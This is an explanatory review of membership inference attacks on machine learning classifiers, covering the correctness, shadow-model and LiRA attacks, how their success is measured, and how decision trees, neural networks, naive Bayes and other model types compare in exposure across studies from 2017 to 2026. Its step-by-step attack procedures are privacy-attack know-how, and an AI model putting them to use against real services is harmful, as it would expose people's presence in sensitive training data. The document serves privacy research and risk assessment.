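# How the type of a machine learning model affects its exposure to membership inference

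## What membership inference is and how its success is measured

In a membership inference attack, an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data of a machine learning model, called the target model. Records that were in the training data are members, and all others are non-members. How often the attacker guesses right depends on the data, the attack, and the model type, meaning the family of learning algorithm that produced the model, such as decision trees or neural networks.

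Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of its patients with a certain cancer to predict which drug dose will suit a new patient, and offers the model to other clinics as an online service. An outsider who already has one person's medical measurements can send them to the service and study the answer. If the answer reveals that this person's record was in the training data, the outsider learns that the person has cancer, even though the model never outputs a diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used a similar example in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, which brought membership inference to classification models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to an earlier genomics study, which detected one person's genome in a dataset from the dataset's published statistics. In an example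 from *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018), an employer queries a cancer centre's prediction service, works out that a job applicant was a patient there, and hires someone else whose healthcare he expects to cost less.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) describes two ways in which membership can be sensitive. The record may contain a confidential field, such as a diagnosis, which membership then confirms. Or the whole training set may come from a sensitive setting, such as an addiction programme, so that being in it is revealing even if no single field is. The review also questions how often this matters in practice. Unless the training data cover an entire population, several people may share the details the attacker knows,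 so the target can plausibly deny being the one in the data. If the data do cover the entire population, learning that someone is a member reveals nothing new. This objection is strongest against attempts to deduce a particular field of a record, and weaker in the hospital example, where everyone in the training set has the disease and the attacker already holds the full record.

Membership inference also covers only part of what a model can reveal about people. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model that reveals a link between a visible trait and a genetic risk. That link exposes everyone with the trait, including people whose data the model's creators never had. Membership risk is only the additional exposure a person faces from being in the training data.

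### What a query returns

A classification model sorts records into classes. For each record it receives, a typical service returns a prediction vector, which lists one probability per class. The hospital's model might return 0.92 for "low dose", 0.06 for "medium" and 0.02 for "high", and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. An attacker who can only send records and read the answers has black-box access. Some services return only the label, which gives the attacker less information. White-box access also includes the model's internal parameters. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) judge in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that it adds little, because the strongest single clue to membership is the model's loss on the record. The loss is a penalty that shrinks as the probability of the correct class rises, and an attacker who knows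 the correct class can compute it from the prediction vector.

Model types arrive at these probabilities by quite different routes.

Naive Bayes estimates how common each class is and how often each feature value occurs within each class. It treats the features as independent of one another once the class is known, according to scikit-learn's *Naive Bayes* page. The model multiplies the estimates together using Bayes' theorem and outputs the resulting class probabilities.

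For two classes, logistic regression learns one weight per feature and a constant. It adds the weighted features and the constant, then passes the sum t through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−t), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Training a k-nearest-neighbours model involves little more than storing the records. For a new record, the model finds the k closest stored records and outputs the share of each class among them. If four of five neighbours are "low dose" patients, it gives "low dose" a probability of 0.8.

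A decision tree repeatedly splits the training records with a question about one feature, such as "is the patient over 60?", picking whichever question looks best at that point. A new record follows the answers down to an end point, called a leaf. The tree's probability for a class is the fraction of training records in that leaf that belong to the class (scikit-learn, *Decision Trees*).

Random forests and boosting combine many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of records and features, then averages the trees' outputs. The copy of scikit-learn's manual distributed by Debian recommends this approach because a single tree chooses each split without considering later ones. Boosting grows trees one after another, fits each new tree to the remaining errors, and converts the running total into probabilities. XGBoost is a popular implementation of boosting.

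A neural network passes the record through layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear function between them. The softmax then turns the final layer's scores into class probabilities. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each lowering the loss on a small batch of training records.

### Three ways to attack

The simplest attack, the correctness attack, needs only the model's predicted label and the record's true label. The attacker answers "member" if they match and "non-member" if they do not. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general version for any loss with an upper limit B, in which the attacker answers "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by B. When the loss is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one, this is the same rule. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr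 and colleagues, 2020) calls the correctness attack the gap attack, because its success follows directly from the generalisation gap, the model's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on unseen data. The attack is mainly used as a baseline. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) treats its result as a lower-bound estimate of how vulnerable a classifier is, since any attacker with query access and the true label can run it.

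The shadow-model attack by Shokri and colleagues uses the target model's whole prediction vector. The attacker does not know in advance how the vectors of members differ from those of non-members, so the attacker trains imitations of the target model, called shadow models, on known data.

1. The attacker collects data that resemble the target's training data. Shokri and colleagues tried three sources: records synthesised by searching for inputs that the target classifies with high confidence, records drawn from the known frequency of each feature's values, and a noisy version of real data.
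2. The attacker trains several shadow models on these data, using the same algorithm as the target or, if the algorithm is a secret, the same commercial service. Shokri and colleagues trained 10 shadow models for hospital data and 100 for images.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and marks the outputs "in". The attacker then queries it with an equal number of records from outside its training set and marks those outputs "out".
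4. On these marked outputs the attacker trains a further classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" from "out", with a separate one for each class.
5. The attacker queries the target model with the record in question and passes the prediction vector to the attack model for the record's true class, which returns the verdict.

This procedure does not require the target to be a neural network. Shokri and colleagues ran it against Google's and Amazon's services without knowing which algorithms those services used. One target was a Google-trained model that used Texas hospital discharge records to predict which of 100 procedures was a patient's main one. For half of the procedures, more than 70% of the records that the attack marked as members really were members, compared with 50% for random guessing.

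**LiRA.** *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which accounts for some records being harder to predict than others. A model usually predicts a typical record confidently and correctly whether or not it was in the training data, but may predict an unusual record that way only if it was. A single loss cut-off for all records can therefore mistake easy records for training records. LiRA instead estimates, for each record, what the target model's output would look like with the record in the training data and without it.

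1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them on data that include the record and half on data that leave it out. In practice each shadow model gets a random half of a large pool, so that one batch of models serves for every record in the pool.
2. The attacker queries every shadow model with the record and notes p, the probability on the correct class. The attacker rescales p to log(p/(1 − p)), because the rescaled values follow a bell curve fairly closely and the raw probabilities do not.
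3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from the models trained with the record and another to the values from the models trained without it. That takes only two means and two variances.
4. The attacker queries the target, rescales its answer in the same way, and divides the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve. The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence of membership.

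A hypothetical example shows why the comparison has to be made per record. Suppose the target model gives a patient's correct class a probability of 0.95, which rescales to about 2.9. If the shadow models average 3 with this patient's record and 1 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is about 6.6 in favour of membership. For another patient, the averages might be 3 with the record and 2.9 without it. The same probability of 0.95 then gives a ratio of almost exactly 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

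LiRA requires a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their datasets, and each took about six minutes to train for small images. They also describe an offline variant that needs less computation. It uses only models trained without the record and measures how surprising the target's confidence would be for a non-member. In their tests it lost at most a fifth of the full attack's detections at a strict setting. Jebreel and Sánchez found a much larger loss on one image model, from 10.3% of members detected to 3.3%, so the offline variant is a less dependable substitute than the original figures suggest. A newer attack, RMIA, reaches comparable power with far fewer shadow models, according to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026). LiRA is still the main attack against which new ones are compared, as *Calibrating One-Round Membership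 Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes. Jebreel and Sánchez add that its rivals do not beat it once the attacker can train more than 128 shadow models. LiRA also works outside neural networks, and *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) applies it to decision trees, random forests and XGBoost.

### Measuring success

The standard test is a game that Yeom and colleagues formalised. A referee trains a model and flips a fair coin. Depending on the result, the referee gives the attacker either a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same population, and the attacker must say which it is. Members and non-members are equally likely, so blind guessing is right 50% of the time.

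Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members against model A, and marks 6,000 of the members and 4,000 of the non-members as members. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of members that the attacker identifies, here 60%. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly marks as members, here 40%. Accuracy is the share of all 20,000 records that the attacker classifies correctly. Here that is 6,000 members and 6,000 non-members, or 60%. Precision is the share of records marked as members that really are members, here 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%. Yeom and colleagues prefer advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for random guessing and 20 percentage points here.

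Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker chooses the threshold above which to call a record a member. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

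Against model B, the attacker marks only 2,010 members and 10 non-members as members, and can say nothing useful about the rest. It classifies 2,010 members and 9,990 non-members correctly, so its accuracy is again exactly 60%.

| Measure | Blind guessing | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 50% | 60% | 99.5% |
| True positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate | 0.1% | 0.15% | 20.1% |

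The last row gives the number of members the attacker can identify while wrongly accusing at most one non-member in a thousand, here 10 people. The attack on model B already meets that limit. Against model A, suppose the attacker has only a yes-or-no signal, as in the correctness attack. The attacker can then cut 4,000 false accusations to 10 only by keeping one accusation in 400 at random, which leaves 15 correctly identified members. Almost every patient in the hospital's data could therefore still plausibly deny being in it if the hospital used model A, whereas the attack on model B identifies a fifth of them nearly beyond doubt.

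Carlini and colleagues argued against judging attacks by accuracy and AUC because an attack can score above chance on them without identifying members reliably. On a standard image classifier, an attack that labels the records with the lowest loss as members reached 60% accuracy. Yet among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, only 48% were members. The attack was good at recognising non-members but useless for confidently identifying members. An attack can also have similar AUCs on two models but find far more members of one at a low false positive rate. Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA on a model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and on a more heavily regularised model for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The AUCs were 76.5% and 75.3%, but at a 0.1% false positive rate LiRA found 10.3% of the CIFAR-10 model's members and 3.1% of the CIFAR-100 model's.

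Older results need to be converted before they can be compared with newer ones. Shokri and colleagues reported precision and recall, and for one CIFAR-10 network the median precision was 0.71 with recall of almost 1. With equal numbers of members and non-members, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 41%. The attack was clearly better than chance, but it would not have flagged most of the same records under a stricter limit on false positives.

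Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on how common members are among the people the attacker might ask about. If members make up a share π of those people, precision is π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If only one person in a hundred is a member, precision falls from 99.5% to 67% against model B, and to about 1.5% against model A. In their review, Jebreel and colleagues count an attack as reliable only if its precision reaches 95% when one person in ten is a member. The attack on model B narrowly passes, at 95.7%. The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate does not depend on π, which is one reason it has become the usual headline figure.

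Even that figure is an average over records. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, cite an experiment in which the average true positive rate was 4% at a 0.1% false positive rate, but reached 99.9% for some records. They also find two faults in how researchers usually compute the average. First, researchers draw every shadow model's training data from the same limited pool, which makes the models' outputs look less variable than they would be on fresh data. When each training set contains half the pool, the estimated variance can be about half its true value, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. Second, researchers apply a single threshold to all records' scores, which gives some records a much higher false positive rate than others. Jälkö and colleagues warn that this can distort conclusions about which learning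 algorithms are more private, so a small difference between two model types on this measure is weak evidence that one is safer.

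## What experiments on the same data found

To isolate the effect of model type, an experiment must change only the learning algorithm and keep the records, training set size and attack the same. Long, Bindschaedler and Gunter ran a small experiment of this kind in *Towards Measuring Membership Privacy* (2017), and Truex and colleagues ran a larger one in 2018. Both groups worked before LiRA and judged attacks mainly by accuracy and precision, so their results show more about how well attacks do on average than about whether they can identify individual members with confidence.

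### Four model types on seven datasets, 2018

Truex and colleagues used scikit-learn to train a decision tree, a logistic regression, a k-nearest-neighbours model with k = 5 and a naive Bayes model, and ran the shadow-model attack on each. They used seven datasets. Adult holds 48,842 census records with 14 features, from which the model predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. MNIST holds 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour photographs. The other four come from shopping histories released for a Kaggle competition, in which each record shows, as ones and zeros, which products a shopper bought. Truex and colleagues clustered the shoppers into 10, 20, 50 or 100 profiles, and the model predicts a shopper's profile.

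Truex and colleagues used a random sample of 10,000 records and 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the records into ten parts and holds out each part in turn. They averaged the results over 10 runs. The table gives attack accuracy in per cent, with precision in brackets. Guessing scores 50 on both.

| Dataset (classes) | Decision tree | Logistic regression | k-nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes |
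|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (2) | 59.9 (55.5) | 50.2 (50.1) | 51.2 (51.4) | 50.2 (50.2) |
| MNIST (10) | 61.8 (56.7) | 54.4 (53.3) | 50.6 (50.4) | 50.8 (50.5) |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 90.4 (83.9) | 67.4 (70.3) | 68.3 (66.0) | 50.0 (50.0) |
| Purchases-10 | 82.3 (73.9) | 66.8 (64.6) | 53.8 (53.5) | 51.0 (50.6) |
| Purchases-20 | 89.0 (81.9) | 80.5 (75.9) | 55.9 (55.4) | 51.3 (50.8) |
| Purchases-50 | 93.7 (88.9) | 88.6 (81.6) | 59.6 (58.2) | 53.5 (52.1) |
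| Purchases-100 | 95.7 (92.2) | 90.2 (83.8) | 62.2 (60.1) | 57.6 (54.9) |

The decision tree is the most exposed model in every row. Attacks on naive Bayes come within 1.3 points of guessing on five of the seven datasets, which Truex and colleagues attribute to how little any one record shifts the model's estimates. The order of the models between these two depends on the data. Logistic regression is 13 to 29 points more exposed than k-nearest neighbours on the purchase data, but the two are nearly level on CIFAR-10, where which one is more exposed depends on whether the measure is accuracy or precision.

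One summary table in the paper lists k-nearest neighbours as the most exposed model on Purchases-100, with an accuracy of 95.7%, and the decision tree at 62.2%. The main results give these figures the other way round, so the table almost certainly has the two labels swapped.

The data matter at least as much as the model type. The four purchase datasets describe the same population of shoppers, yet the attack on the decision tree improves from 82.3% with 10 profiles to 95.7% with 100. The attack on logistic regression improves even more, narrowing the gap between the two models from 15 points to 6. Logistic regression on Purchases-100 is far more exposed than the tree is on Adult.

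Truex and colleagues attribute the trend to the way a classifier divides the space of possible records into regions, one or more per class. With more classes, the regions become smaller and fit more tightly around the training records, so a single record is more likely to move a boundary. They also measured how much records of the same class differ from one another. This spread rises from 0.14 on Adult to 0.16 on MNIST and 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and attack accuracy on the tree rises with it. The spread hardly changes across the four purchase datasets (0.38 to 0.39), so it cannot explain the rise in attack accuracy there. The number of classes and the spread together do not correctly rank the datasets by exposure either, because the tree is more exposed on CIFAR-10 than on Purchases-10, although both have ten classes and CIFAR-10 has the smaller spread.

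If members and non-members were equally numerous, as the 50% baseline implies, the true and false positive rates can be calculated from the attack's accuracy and precision. For the decision tree, this gives a true positive rate above 99% on all seven datasets, so the attack identified nearly every member. It also wrongly labelled many non-members as members, with a false positive rate of about 80% on Adult, 19% on CIFAR-10 and 8.5% on Purchases-100.

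A tree that has fitted its training data perfectly outputs only probabilities of 0 and 1, so an attacker using the correctness attack could meet a strict limit on false positives only by discarding accusations at random, as with the hypothetical model A. At a false positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, the attacker would identify only about 0.5% of the members. The tree's first place in the table therefore reflects average exposure, and a model with lower attack accuracy could still expose more people at a strict limit.

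### The neural network column

Truex and colleagues' precision results include a fifth column, headed "NN" for neural network. They copied its figures from Shokri and colleagues' paper to compare with their own. That paper shows what produced each figure.

| Dataset | "NN" precision (%) | Model that produced it | Decision tree precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 50.3 | Google's service, type unknown | 55.5 |
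| MNIST | 51.7 | Google's service, type unknown | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | Convolutional neural network | 83.9 |
| Purchases-10 | 55.0 | Google's service, type unknown | 73.9 |
| Purchases-20 | 59.0 | Google's service, type unknown | 81.9 |
| Purchases-50 | 86.0 | Google's service, type unknown | 88.9 |
| Purchases-100 | 93.5 | Google's service, type unknown | 92.2 |

Six of the seven figures are for models that Google's prediction service trained, and Google did not disclose their type. Shokri and colleagues also trained their own neural network on the 100-class purchase data, which they list separately from the Google model. The Google model reached 99.9% accuracy on its training data and 65.6% on unseen data, while the neural network reached 83.0% and 67.0%. Of the models they compared on these data, Google's leaked the most.

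Truex and colleagues report that the decision tree had the highest precision on every dataset except Purchases-100. That exception depends on a Google model of unknown type, so it is not evidence about whether neural networks or trees are more exposed. For the same reason, neither is the tree's lead on Adult, MNIST and the three smaller purchase tasks.

In the two remaining comparisons, the attack did better against the decision tree than against a neural network. The 78.0% on CIFAR-10 is from a neural network, but it is the median over classes for a network trained on 2,500 images. With 10,000 images, the size of Truex and colleagues' sample, the median precision was 72%, further below the tree's 83.9%. On the 100-class purchase data, Shokri and colleagues' tests of defences included an undefended network with one hidden layer of 256 units. The attack reached 87% precision and 92% accuracy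 on it, against 92.2% and 95.7% on the tree. Both comparisons use results from two laboratories, which prepared the purchase data differently and used different attack models, so a lead of four or five points on that data could easily come from something other than the model type.

### Three classifiers trained on 1,000 records, 2017

Long and colleagues trained a neural network and simpler models on the same records. They used the Adult dataset and a version of the purchase data with 836 yes-or-no features, one per product category, and 10 shopper profiles. From each dataset they drew 2,000 candidate records and trained on 1,000 of them. The network had one hidden layer of 64 units. The logistic regression used the Weka toolkit's code for logistic model trees, which combine logistic regression with decision trees, so it may differ from the plain logistic regression that Truex and colleagues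 used.

The attacker in this experiment was strong: they knew all 2,000 candidate records, the size of the training set and the learning algorithm, but not which half of the records was used for training. For each record under attack, the attacker trained ten shadow models, five with the record and five without, and averaged the prediction vectors within each group. The attacker labeled the record a member if the target model's prediction was closer to the "with" average. Long and colleagues attacked 100 records in each of 100 rounds, swapping the training and held-out halves within each round so that each record was a member exactly half the time.

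| Data and model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Attack precision | Attack recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, neural network | 100.0 | 64.3 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 90.9 |
| Purchase, logistic regression | 100.0 | 62.4 | 78.9 | 73.1 | 91.9 |
| Purchase, naive Bayes | 86.4 | 72.0 | 59.6 | 69.5 | 40.4 |
| Adult, neural network | 85.6 | 85.7 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 87.1 | 85.4 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 38.2 |
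| Adult, naive Bayes | 84.5 | 84.1 | 51.3 | 58.8 | 10.3 |

On the purchase data, exposure differed clearly between the three model types. Naive Bayes was the least exposed and also the most accurate on unseen records. The neural network and the logistic regression both fitted their training data perfectly and did about equally well on new data, yet the attack was 6 percentage points more accurate against the network. On Adult, the attack's accuracy was between 51% and 54% for all three types. Truex and colleagues later found much the same for every type except trees.

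Some individuals were more exposed than these averages suggest. On the purchase data, naive Bayes was sensitive to certain records, and the attack succeeded on most of those. On Adult, the attack on the network was close to guessing on average but highly accurate on some records. Against naive Bayes and logistic regression, its accuracy did not reach 70% on any record.

Long and colleagues' neural network result cannot fill the gap in Truex and colleagues' table, which lacks a real neural network, because the two experiments produced different scores for the same model types. Attacks on naive Bayes scored 59.6% in Long and colleagues' 2017 experiment and 51.0% on the ten-class purchase data in Truex and colleagues' 2018 experiment. Attacks on logistic regression scored 78.9% and 66.8%. Long and colleagues trained on far fewer records, which gives each one more weight, and they used a stronger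 attack. Against the same neural network on the same purchase data, their reproduction of the shadow-model attack scored 66.8%, while their own attack scored 85.3%. That 18.5-point difference, due to the attack alone, is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring model types in either experiment. Long and colleagues trained no decision tree, so the early work contains no like-for-like test of trees against neural networks.

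### Stronger attacks on tables, 2026

*SoK* (Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues, January 2026), named for the "systematisation of knowledge" review format in security research, reports a broader test. The researchers attacked six model types (naive Bayes, logistic regression, a single decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and a small neural network) on nine tabular datasets. The datasets ranged from 318 to 48,446 records and covered patients, students, household finances, shopping and Foursquare check-in locations. The researchers ran two shadow-model attacks, as well as LiRA and RMIA with up to 256 shadow models each.

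Pêra and colleagues also found the tree-based models (random forests, XGBoost and decision trees) clearly more vulnerable to LiRA and RMIA than naive Bayes, logistic regression and the neural network. The median attack AUC was above 55% for random forests and XGBoost. Overall, though, the attacks were far less successful than those of 2018. Averaged over the six model types, LiRA's AUC ranged from 48% to 59% depending on the dataset, and at a 1% false positive rate LiRA found between 1% and 5% of the members.

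Pêra and colleagues conclude that these attacks perform poorly on tabular data, but their accuracy figures suggest that the attacks also fell short of what was possible. The correctness attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. Its accuracy is 50% plus half the generalisation gap, and its AUC is the same because it gives only a yes-or-no signal. Pêra and colleagues single out a random forest trained on the Foursquare data, which had a generalisation gap of 41 points but an AUC of only 50.7% under LiRA. The correctness attack would have scored about 70% on this forest. LiRA trains hundreds of shadow models and still did worse, so it probably failed to use an available signal. The two shadow-model attacks look weaker still. One of them averaged an AUC of 38.5% on the Foursquare data, so reversing its answers would have worked better.

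The training and test accuracies can be used to check the ranking without relying on how well LiRA worked. The first three columns of figures below are averages over the nine datasets, calculated from the accuracies that Pêra and colleagues report. The last two give the AUC of the full versions of LiRA and RMIA on one dataset, Cirrhosis, which records the survival of 417 patients with liver disease. For these two columns, the attacker's shadow models were of the same type as the target.

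| Target model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Correctness attack | LiRA, Cirrhosis | RMIA, Cirrhosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 98.9 | 72.1 | 63.4 | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| Random forest | 91.7 | 69.3 | 61.2 | 62.7 | 58.3 |
| Decision tree | 77.5 | 57.6 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 59.4 |
| Neural network | 86.8 | 72.5 | 57.1 | 58.5 | 51.6 |
| Logistic regression | 83.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 51.8 | 54.0 |
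| Naive Bayes | 69.6 | 62.1 | 53.7 | 57.6 | 52.7 |

The three tree-based models rank above the other three on all three measures. The Cirrhosis columns are weak evidence on their own, because only about 53 non-members remained for testing the attack after Pêra and colleagues divided the data, and with so few records chance typically shifts an AUC by around 6 points. The correctness column covers all nine datasets and is more stable. Its ranking of the neural network, logistic regression and naive Bayes also matches what Long and colleagues found on the purchase data in 2017. The ranking has therefore held up better than the size of the differences, but the 2026 comparison does not include k-nearest neighbours, which Truex and colleagues had placed between logistic regression and naive Bayes on most datasets.

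Results on the Adult dataset show how much the measured exposure of one model type can vary. In 2018 the attack on a decision tree was 59.9% accurate. In 2026 Pêra and colleagues' six model types, including a decision tree, averaged an AUC of 50.9% under LiRA, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, so the tree's AUC cannot have reached 53%. They limited their tree to at most 10 successive questions. It correctly classified 85.8% of its training records and 85.3% of unseen ones, so it had memorized almost nothing about particular people that an attack could reveal.

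Boosted trees can be extremely exposed on different data. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, published in September 2026, reports attacks on models of 250 boosted trees trained on the 100-class purchase data. LiRA reached an AUC of 93.8% when each tree could make up to 3 successive splits and 98.9% when it could make up to 7. In Pêra and colleagues' experiment on the 20-class purchase data, the average for the six model types was 53.2%, and the spread around it implies that XGBoost stayed below 58%. The two experiments differ in the number of classes, the training settings and the number of shadow models, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the gap. A single risk figure for boosted trees that fit one experiment would be off by some 40 points for the other.

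The September paper also shows that the choice of attack can hide differences between models. Its new attack computes LiRA's ratio for a record and then compares it with the ratios of other records from the same population. On the trees with 7 questions, LiRA, RMIA and the new attack had nearly identical AUCs, between 98.9% and 99.1%. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, however, LiRA found 3.8% of the members, RMIA 23.1% and the new attack 31.3%. On the trees with 5 questions, LiRA found the same share as before, while the new attack found 23.6%. A comparison using only LiRA would therefore have rated the two models equally risky at that false positive rate.

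Small two-class datasets rarely give clear results at low false positive rates, even for trees. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* covers about 73,600 combinations of dataset, tree-based model type and training settings, on six two-class tasks, mostly medical. It tests whether random guessing could have found as many members with the same number of false accusations. Only 451 combinations passed this significance test at the looser of two low false positive rates, and 97 at the stricter one. The others may still be vulnerable, since a dataset of a few hundred or a few thousand people contains too few non-members to test a rate of one in a thousand properly. The evidence for ranking model types on such data therefore still comes from average measures such as AUC.

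A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables. It predicts on a new table by taking that table's labelled rows as input, without adjusting its parameters. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) describes a LiRA attack on two such models, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, which had clinical records of pregnant women as their labelled rows. The attack's success approached 100% for the most vulnerable records. The paper compares these models with PrivTab, its own method with a formal privacy guarantee, so it does not show whether they are more exposed than a random forest or a logistic regression trained on the same records.

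## How strongly model type predicts attack success

Truex and colleagues call the type of the target model a strong indicator of its vulnerability. If so, knowing the type should reduce the error in forecasting an attack's success. We can test this on their own results by leaving out one of their seven datasets and forecasting the attack accuracy on each of its four models from the other six. Guessing the overall average every time gives a typical error of 16.6 percentage points (root mean squared error). Guessing the average for the model's type cuts the error to 12.4 points, which leaves about three quarters of it. For the decision tree on Adult, the type average forecasts 85.5%, but the attack scored 59.9%.

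This test uses only the model's type. A forecaster may also know how much training data the model had or how large its generalisation gap is, in which case the test should measure how much the type adds to the prediction. A hospital knows the size of its dataset before it picks a learning algorithm, but it can measure the gap only after training. The gap also depends partly on the algorithm, since an unrestricted decision tree usually fits its training data perfectly. Comparing types at the same gap therefore removes part of the effect of choosing one type over another. That comparison suits an auditor examining a finished model, but a hospital still choosing an algorithm learns more from comparing types on similar data, whatever gaps result.

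### A meta-analysis of 1,910 experiments

A 2023 meta-analysis, posted as a preprint on Research Square, covers privacy risks in machine learning and their implications for the use of health data. The reviewers searched the literature up to September 2022 and selected 115 papers, 111 of which contained measured results. They pooled 42 of the papers, which supplied 1,910 experimental scenarios. Across these scenarios, the attacks averaged 65% accuracy, 65% precision, 74% recall and an AUC of 61%.

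To compare datasets of different shapes, the reviewers used a measure they call partitioned density, which combines the numbers of records, classes and features into one figure and accounts for the relationship between them. A low value means the data are sparse, with few records for the number of classes and features. For example, sorting the same shoppers into 100 profiles instead of 10 makes the data sparser. In sparse data, a person is more likely to have a unique combination of values.

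The reviewers estimated the effect of density while holding model type and generalisation gap fixed. They gave each dataset and study its own baseline, so that one study with unusually successful attacks would not distort the rest, and then sorted the scenarios into bands by gap and by density. The first table gives the adjusted attack accuracy in per cent for each band of the generalisation gap. The brackets hold the 95% confidence interval, followed by the number of scenarios.

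| Generalisation gap | Decision tree | Neural network | Regression | k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 17.4 points | 70.5 (64.0–77.1; 52) | 56.3 (53.0–59.5; 190) | 74.7 (58.5–91.0; 1) | 55.9 (37.2–74.7; 1) |
| 17.4 to 34.1 points | 75.3 (67.7–82.8; 11) | 64.7 (61.0–68.4; 51) | 93.0 (80.2–100; 2) | 59.6 (40.8–78.3; 1) |
| 34.1 points or more | 77.2 (69.3–85.1; 8) | 78.8 (73.6–84.0; 39) | 91.1 (74.3–100; 1) | 58.0 (44.7–71.3; 2) |

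How well model type predicts attack success depends on the gap. When the gap is small, attacks on trees are 14 points more accurate than attacks on neural networks, and the two intervals do not overlap. When the gap is large, attacks on trees are 1.6 points less accurate, but the interval runs from 11.1 points less accurate to 7.7 points more accurate, so there is no detectable difference.

The correctness attack's accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between training and test accuracy, so it would reach at most 58.7% on a model with a gap under 17.4 points. The estimate for neural networks is below that figure, and the estimate for trees is well above it. If the pooled estimate is right, attackers must be getting some further signal from trees with a small gap.

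The second table gives attack accuracy by density. Its last row counts the scenarios behind each column.

| Partitioned density | Decision tree | Neural network | Regression | Naive Bayes | k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6.7 (sparsest) | 86.4 | 70.9 | 76.1 | 60.7 | 56.1 |
| 6.7 to 16.8 | 77.2 | 67.4 | 76.7 | 45.1 | 50.5 |
| 16.8 to 33.1 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 71.3 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
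| 33.1 or more (densest) | 63.9 | 53.9 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| Scenarios | 72 | 396 | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Trees are more exposed than neural networks in every row, by about 10 to 19 points. On the sparsest data the difference is 15.5 points, with an interval from 5.5 to 25.4. Data density matters about as much as the choice between trees and neural networks. Attack accuracy is lower in the densest band than in the sparsest by 22.5 points for trees, 21.7 for regression models and 17.0 for neural networks. On the densest data, the accuracy of attacks on every type except trees is within five points of random guessing.

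The reviewers also write that attacks on regression models were 18.5 points more accurate than attacks on neural networks on sparse data, with an interval from 2.0 to 35.0. But their density estimates are 76.1 for regression models and 70.9 for neural networks, a difference of only 5.2 points. The 18.5 almost certainly belongs to the comparison at small gaps, where the estimates are 74.7 and 56.3, a difference of 18.4. If so, it is based on a single experiment with a regression model.

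Researchers found a similar pattern in image classifiers adapted from pretrained networks. In their experiments, attack success at a low false positive rate fell as the number of training examples per class grew, following a power law. They could predict the logarithm of the difference between the true and false positive rates from the logarithms of the number of examples per class and the number of classes, without knowing how well the finished model generalises.

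### The best predictor depends on the type

The meta-analysis is most informative where it compares density and the gap as predictors within each model type. The reviewers measured how much each factor reduced the residual sum of squares, which is the squared forecasting error left over after fitting. They scaled the better predictor to 1.0. These are the results for attack accuracy:

| Model type | Studies | Scenarios | Importance of density | Importance of the gap |
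|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 3 | 33 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 15 | 260 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Regression | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Naive Bayes | 1 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

For trees, density reduces the error more than three times as much as the generalisation gap does, while for neural networks the gap reduces it more. The banded estimates show the same pattern. From the smallest gaps to the largest, attack accuracy rises by 22.5 points on neural networks but only 6.6 on trees. An auditor who relied on the gap alone would therefore learn much about a neural network's exposure but little about a tree's, and could pass a tree that has a small gap but is still badly exposed.

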